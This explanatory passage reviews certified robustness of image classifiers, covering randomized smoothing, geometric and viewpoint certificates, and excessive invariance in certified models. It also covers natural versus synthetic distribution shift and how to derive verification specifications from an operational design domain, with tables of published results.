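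The number of copies also limits the radius. If 100 copies all get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.933, because a class with that probability would win all 100 votes about once in 1,000 trials. The radius is then at most 1.5σ, compared with 3.2σ for 10,000 copies. A large certified radius therefore requires running the network many times for each image.

Two published radii can differ even if the networks are equally stable, because the radius also depends on the statistical method used to compute it. With many classes, a standard method divides the 0.1 per cent risk among all of them, which makes each bound more cautious. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents a way to divide it among effectively three to five classes on ImageNet, which gives less cautious certificates for the same network without extra computation.

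The guarantee also applies only to the ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A program that uses a finite number can occasionally return a different answer when the vote is close.

### Invariance by construction

An exactly invariant architecture needs no verifier, because its design guarantees the same answer for every image in an orbit. If a network with built-in invariance to quarter-turns classifies an upright image correctly, it also classifies the three rotated versions correctly, so its certified accuracy for quarter-turns equals its ordinary accuracy.

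A proof that a network is invariant to one transformation no longer holds if a subsampling layer breaks the symmetry, and it doesn't guarantee invariance to other transformations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* found that a design that made networks much more robust to shifts didn't significantly improve their robustness to rotation or scaling.

### Certified results

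Li and colleagues used smoothing to produce the first rigorous certificates of this kind on full-size ImageNet photographs. The table gives certified accuracies on 500 images from each dataset, with the range in brackets.

| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 98.2% (±50%) | 87.0% (±40%) | 70.0% (±40%) |
| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
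| Scaling | 97.2% (±30%) | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) |

In their comparison, DeepG certified only 10.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images for the same rotations and none for the same scaling.

A classifier with a certificate can be less accurate than one without. When Li and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes of size on ImageNet, their smoothed classifier stayed correct on 36.4 per cent of the images, and an ordinary network, which has no certificate, on 49.8 per cent. For changes of brightness, the smoothed classifier did better, with 70.4 per cent against 18.4 per cent.

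Recent progress on certificates without statistical risk has mostly been in speed. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's slow searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Both versions certified the same share of images for rotation:

| Dataset and range | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | DeepG, seconds per image | New version |
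|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.6 |

The extra speed allows finer splitting of the range. On MNIST, certified accuracy rose from 86 per cent with pieces of 6° to 98 per cent with pieces of 1°. For scaling on CIFAR-10, the new version certified 75 per cent of the images, compared with 69 per cent for DeepG. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it certified 18 per cent for rotations of up to 5°. Each figure comes from 100 images, so a result of 65 per cent, for example, is uncertain by about nine points either way.

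A flat rotation of the picture is a poor model of a camera that turns to the side, because the far edge of a sign then shrinks more than the near edge. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the DeepG approach to such changes of viewpoint. For an MNIST network, the certified share fell quickly as the range widened:

| Camera turns sideways by up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
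|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

No traffic-sign images were certified for any of six camera movements, although 178 of the attempts were inconclusive because they ran out of time. A classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible was certified for 1 per cent of images when the camera turned by up to 1°. These results let a developer guarantee almost nothing, though they don't prove that the networks fail on all the uncertified images.

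The result also depended on how the software filled the edge of the picture left empty by the turn, where a real camera would show more of the scene. For turns of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34 per cent of images when the edge was black and 42 per cent when it repeated or mirrored the nearby pixels.

All these methods require someone to choose the transformation in advance. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the likely changes from data. For each image, the method finds the 500 most similar images and measures the directions in which these differ. It then adds random noise mainly along those directions and certifies a region that is long in directions where the neighbours vary a lot and narrow where they vary little.

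On a task of recognising smiles, this method certified 92 of 100 test images at σ = 0.5, compared with 45 for noise spread evenly over all directions. However, σ multiplies a different amount of variation in each method, so the certified regions differ in size as well as shape. The new region also extends only along the directions found from the neighbours, so a small change to a few pixels can fall outside it, and a developer can't describe the region as simply as "up to 10°".

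## How can a proved invariance mislead about deployment?

Suppose a developer proves that a road sign classifier is invariant to mirroring. The test set contains right-turn arrows but no left-turn arrows. The classifier labels every test image correctly and the proof succeeds for all of them, so its accuracy and certified accuracy are both 100 per cent. On the road, 4 per cent of the signs are left-turn arrows, and the classifier labels them all as right-turn arrows because they are mirrored right-turn arrows. Its error is 4 per cent overall and 100 per cent on left-turn arrows.

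The proof is correct. A mirrored right-turn arrow is a left-turn arrow, so the developer has proved that the classifier gives both the same answer. Adding left-turn arrows to the test set would reveal the error, but retraining on them wouldn't fix it as long as the classifier stays mirror-invariant.

### A certified classifier that disagrees with people

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a real certified classifier (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). Its certificate allowed each pixel to become up to 0.4 lighter or darker independently, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Another team had proved that, within this limit, the classifier kept the right answer for at least 87 per cent of the MNIST test digits.

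Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within the limit that would make people see a different digit. Their program took a test digit and searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then moved the first digit's pixels towards the second's as far as the limit allowed. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones.

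| Altered digits | People saw a different digit | Classifier matched the original label | Classifier matched people's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 altered by the program | 37% | 96% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | 88% | Not reported | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives 60 per cent instead of 63. Either way, the classifier hardly ever changed its answer, so it disagreed with people about most of the digits that had become something else. On the hand-altered digits, it did about as well as random guessing. The certificate's 87 per cent is correct, but it refers to the digits' original labels.

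Networks that were more resistant to pixel changes tended to agree with people less. When the program's changes led people to read a digit differently, an ordinary network gave the new answer 51 per cent of the time. Binary-ABS, a network designed to resist such changes, did so 8 per cent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks to withstand changes up to a set limit, and those with higher limits agreed with people less. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less than an undefended network did, so lowering the limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

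### Why a small change can alter the meaning

The certificate measures a change by the pixel that changes most, which is a poor guide to what people see. Moving a white 1 on a black background sideways by one pixel can turn some pixels from black to white, a change of 1.0, but the digit is still a 1. Adding the missing strokes of a 4 to the original 1 in dark grey changes no pixel by more than 0.4, so it counts as a smaller change than the shift, even though people may now see a 4.

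No limit can then include the harmless shift and exclude the grey strokes. A certificate that covers the shift therefore requires the classifier to ignore the strokes too.

A better measure of distance would have to place any two images of a 1 closer to each other than either is to any image of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then classify any image perfectly by comparing it with a single example of each class and choosing the nearest.

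*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple classifier that shows the effect. It first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust. But it also removes strokes drawn at 0.4, so a 1 and a 4 can become identical before they reach the network.

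The same problem arises with photographs and with other ways of measuring distance. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and separately added random noise to the original photograph. The two changes were equally large in straight-line distance between pixel values, but people could hardly see the noise. A classifier whose label stays the same under every change of that size must give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image.

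Ordinary training can also make a network excessively invariant by accident. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can run in reverse, from its output to an image. One part of the output determines the class, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class-determining part from one photograph with the ignored part from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. They argue that training rewards a network for finding enough clues to predict the label, but not for using the remaining clues.

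### Why tidy data hides the problem

A classifier can be this invariant and still score well because MNIST is unusually tidy. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so half-drawn grey strokes hardly ever occur. Even an unlimited number of such digits might not include the altered ones.

Tidying can also create clues that work only in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. People use pens of different widths and write at different sizes, so in handwriting generally this number is presumably a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8. But in MNIST it is fairly informative, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel barely affect it.

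They make the argument precise with a simplified task. The correct label is +1 or −1, and each input has two important features:

- x₁ is half the label, so it is always +0.5 or −0.5.
- x₂ is +1 or −1, and agrees with the label with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.

In the world, k might be 100, so x₂ agrees with the label only 50.5 per cent of the time. Tidying the data lowers k, and at k = 1.1, x₂ agrees with the label 95.5 per cent of the time.

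A classifier that uses only x₂ is then 95.5 per cent accurate on the tidy data. Its certified accuracy is also 95.5 per cent for changes of up to 0.99, because reversing the sign of x₂ takes a change of at least 1. But a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, which also reverses the correct label. The certificate therefore covers many inputs that the classifier gets wrong. On untidied data, the classifier would be only 50.5 per cent accurate, even with no changes to the inputs.

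The task also suggests a remedy. If the designer knows that x₂ shouldn't matter, randomising it in training forces the classifier to use x₁. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the training images, which preserves their labels, before applying the pixel changes. The networks then agreed with people more often on the altered digits. It also became harder to train a network to ignore very large pixel changes, which is desirable because some of those changes alter the label. But networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one.

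### Later evidence from digits and colour photographs

These experiments used MNIST digits that people had deliberately altered, so the 12 per cent is not an estimate of how often a digit reader would fail in a post office. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large pixel changes.

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a network can learn to handle both kinds of altered digit. In the table, "same digit" means that people still see the original digit, and "new digit" means that they see another one. The "new digit" tests used the hand-made examples from 2020.

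| Training | Same digit | New digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| On altered digits that people read as before | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On both kinds together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds at once gave a better balance, but on each test one of the other two networks did better. People had to supply the labels because the program can't detect when it has succeeded in changing a digit. When the team trained the ordinary network further on the program's altered digits and kept the original labels, its accuracy on normal test digits fell from 99.9 to 7.9 per cent.

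Even changes within the usual small limit alter the correct labels of some colour photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, a thirteenth of the limit for the digits. An attack program altered all 10,000 test images to fool a very robust network and succeeded on 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify those images, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In about 280 of these (39 per cent), most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else.

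A network with 100 per cent certified accuracy at this limit would have to give the old label to all 727 images. Such a score would be undesirable here, even though the exact number is uncertain because the study was small and its judges belonged to the research team.

Larger limits require a training method that takes such images into account. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) try to train a network to change its answer exactly when people would change theirs. Their method improved on earlier ones at a limit of 16/255 as well as at the usual 8/255.

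### When the proof and the conditions of use don't match

A certificate can also mislead when every transformation in its range preserves the label, because inputs in deployment may fall outside that range. Suppose a sign classifier has a certified accuracy of 90 per cent for tilts of up to 10° either way, and the tilts in deployment are normally distributed around upright with a standard deviation of 8°. About 21 per cent of the signs lean further than 10°. If tilt is unrelated to how hard a sign is to read, the guarantee covers only about 71 per cent of signs (0.79 × 0.90).

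Performance can drop sharply just outside the range a proof covers. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, a network trained to withstand pixel changes of 0.3 kept its original answer for 92 per cent of digits attacked at 0.3, but for 7 per cent at 0.4. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage at one strength of change may vanish at a slightly higher strength, even for large pretrained models. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that models can rank differently at different strengths, which a single average does not show.

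A proof can also cover a transformation that doesn't occur in use while leaving out one that does. A certificate for flat rotation is of little help if the camera never tilts but often faces the sun. Some recent methods try to certify more meaningful changes. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define changes in colour, style, texture and background, and certifies how far each can go before the prediction changes. Unlike rotation, which a developer can check exactly, these changes have no standard measurement, so the researchers had to judge partly by eye whether their mathematical change matched the intended one.

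The same work measures the share of the tested range over which a prediction provably stays the same, but a stable prediction can be wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 test images get a provably stable answer and 80 of those answers are right. The certified accuracy is 80 per cent. If the same images arrived in deployment, without labels, a system that checks stability would approve all 90 answers, with no way to identify the 10 wrong ones.

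Most certificates also cover only a small region around each test image. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) found that regions proved around reference images were too small to contain other images from the test set. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this kind of specification "extremely overfitted". Both papers propose specifying a pattern of active and inactive neurons instead. The developer finds a pattern shared by many images of a class, then proves that the model assigns that class to every input that produces the pattern. In the 2022 paper, these neuron-pattern specifications covered 84 per cent of the MNIST data.

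But these patterns come from the network, so they can reproduce its mistakes. A network whose features are invariant to mirroring produces the same pattern for left-turn and right-turn arrows. A proof that every input with this pattern is classified as a right-turn arrow would again cover the left-turn arrows too.

### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used 204 ImageNet models to test whether classifiers that withstand artificial changes, such as added noise, also cope with natural variation, as developers often hope. One of their natural test sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. Models did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original, even though nobody had altered the new photographs.

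More accurate models usually do better on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues removed this effect. They used ordinary models to predict a model's accuracy on the new test set from its accuracy on the old one. The difference between the actual and predicted accuracy is its effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy predicted from the old set

For example, if ordinary models that score 80 per cent on the old set typically score 68 per cent on the new one, a model that scores 80 and 70 per cent has an effective robustness of 2 points.

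Robustness to artificial changes hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 for deliberate pixel attacks. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main approach that helped, but only sometimes. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Resistance to pixel attacks was more useful for video, where neighbouring frames look almost the same. On one video test set, networks trained against such attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the training also made them less accurate, and the ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points worse on the difficult frames than the ordinary one. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and likewise found that, within the same architecture,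 resistance to attacks trades off against robustness to natural changes.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using digitally altered pictures and photographs taken in bad weather or at night. Average performance on the two sets had a correlation of 0.759, but the results varied by condition.

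| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a realistic name is no guarantee of a realistic test.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw performance, and a generally better network tends to do better on both artificial and natural tests. Taori and colleagues had removed the effect of general performance. Artificial tests may therefore help a developer choose between networks without showing that a particular robustness method will work outdoors. The studies also used different natural changes, since ImageNetV2 wasn't collected to represent bad weather.

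Synthetic images can still improve performance on real ones. *CNS-Bench* reports that training a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of its synthetic images and ImageNet photographs improved accuracy on a real dataset with a similar shift, without significantly reducing accuracy on ImageNet.

### Testing with a real camera

Digital changes are made to a finished photograph, whereas lighting and camera settings affect the picture as it forms. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen and took 202,000 pictures of them in total, under different lighting and camera settings. They trained a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on these pictures and on ImageNet-C, a standard set of digitally corrupted photographs.

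| Training images | ImageNet-C | Camera captures |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, flips and simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, with heavy digital augmentation | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Crops and flips, half of the images from the camera | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Heavy augmentation raised accuracy on digital corruptions by 5.7 points but slightly lowered it on real captures. Training on captures improved accuracy on other captures, but all of them came from the same studio, so the gain might be smaller with another camera. In a separate comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation scored 61.4 per cent on the captures, against 50.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The augmented model had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which may explain part or all of the gain.

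Benchmark photographs taken with a real camera can also differ from those a model sees in deployment. Lens, which chooses the exposure at which the classifier is most confident, had a large advantage over a camera's automatic exposure on a later benchmark built from photographs of printed pictures. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the same pictures again and varied only the print size and the zoom. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 classifiers.

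| Setup | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Lens was 21 points ahead in the original benchmark and slightly behind in all four new setups. Its average advantage also disappeared in a pilot test with four real objects. Twenty pictures are too few for precise figures, and the lighting didn't match the original benchmark's. But the four new setups used the same pictures, lights and manual exposure settings, so print size and zoom must account for most of the 34-point range in accuracy under automatic exposure. A certificate computed on any of these sets would also depend on print size and zoom.

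### From the conditions of use to a specification

A developer can avoid many of these mismatches by describing the conditions of use before choosing what to prove. Engineers call this description an operational design domain. In automated driving, it lists the conditions a system is designed for, such as road types, weather and times of day.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea to aircraft in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It expects the applicant to define the operational design domain of the learned component and show that the data cover it. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, covers the next step, using formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. A general standard can't supply the ranges for a particular camera, so the developer must derive them from the operational design domain.

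The ranges also depend on the task. As Liao (2024) notes in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, a surveillance system should ignore size, while one that grades vegetables has to measure it. Liao also warns against reporting a single average, since a model may work well for rotations below 10° and fail beyond that.

The table does this for an invented delivery robot that reads road signs.

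| Condition of use | Change in the image | What to prove or test |
|---|---|---|
| The camera mount is off by up to 2°, the pavement slopes by up to 5° and posts lean by up to 6° | Rotation of up to 13° | Prove that the answer stays the same |
| Signs are 5 to 20 metres away | Size varies by a factor of 4 | Prove that the answer stays the same |
| The robot sees signs from up to 30° to the side | Width shrinks to as little as 87% | Prove it for a model of the viewpoint |
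| It works at dusk and in rain | No reliable formula | Test with photographs taken in those conditions |
| Left-turn and right-turn arrows both occur | One is the mirror image of the other | Check that the answer changes |

The last row replaces the mistaken invariance with equivariance. If T mirrors the picture, T′ should swap "left turn" and "right turn" in the answer. The developer can check this for a single image by mirroring it and running the classifier. A verifier can then prove that the classifier labels the mirrored arrow "left turn" at every tilt of up to 13°.

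Separate proofs of invariance to tilt, size and viewpoint don't cover a distant sign that is also tilted and seen from the side. If a verifier splits each of the three ranges into 20 parts, covering every combination takes 20³, or 8,000, checks per image, compared with 60 for the separate proofs. The developer may have to prove invariance for a smaller set of combinations and test the rest.

The runway classifier that Durand and colleagues tried to certify in 2026 shows how far apart the required and provable ranges can be. An aircraft approaching in a crosswind points its nose partly into the wind to stay in line with the runway. The angle θ follows from

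sin θ = crosswind speed / airspeed

At 140 knots with a 15-knot crosswind, an aircraft must point about 6° into the wind to fly straight towards the runway, so a camera fixed to its nose turns by that much relative to the runway. Durand and colleagues could certify only 1 per cent of images for sideways turns of up to 1°.

A certificate that holds for 1° either side of each test photograph could still cover this range if the developer had photographs taken every 2° from −5° to 5° and the proof succeeded for all of them. Otherwise, the developer could restrict the operational design domain to the angles the proof covers. If all the test photographs faced straight down the runway, this restriction would limit the system to crosswinds below about 2.4 knots, making it useless at most airports.

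Controlling the camera is sometimes a more practical way to narrow the conditions. In Baek and colleagues' studio, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 32.2 per cent of the captures correctly with automatic exposure and 80.1 per cent with the best manual setting. The researchers chose that setting after seeing the results, and Yuan and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to find a method that chooses well beforehand. But a developer who can keep the lamp, exposure and distance constant, as on a conveyor belt, needs to prove much less about the classifier.
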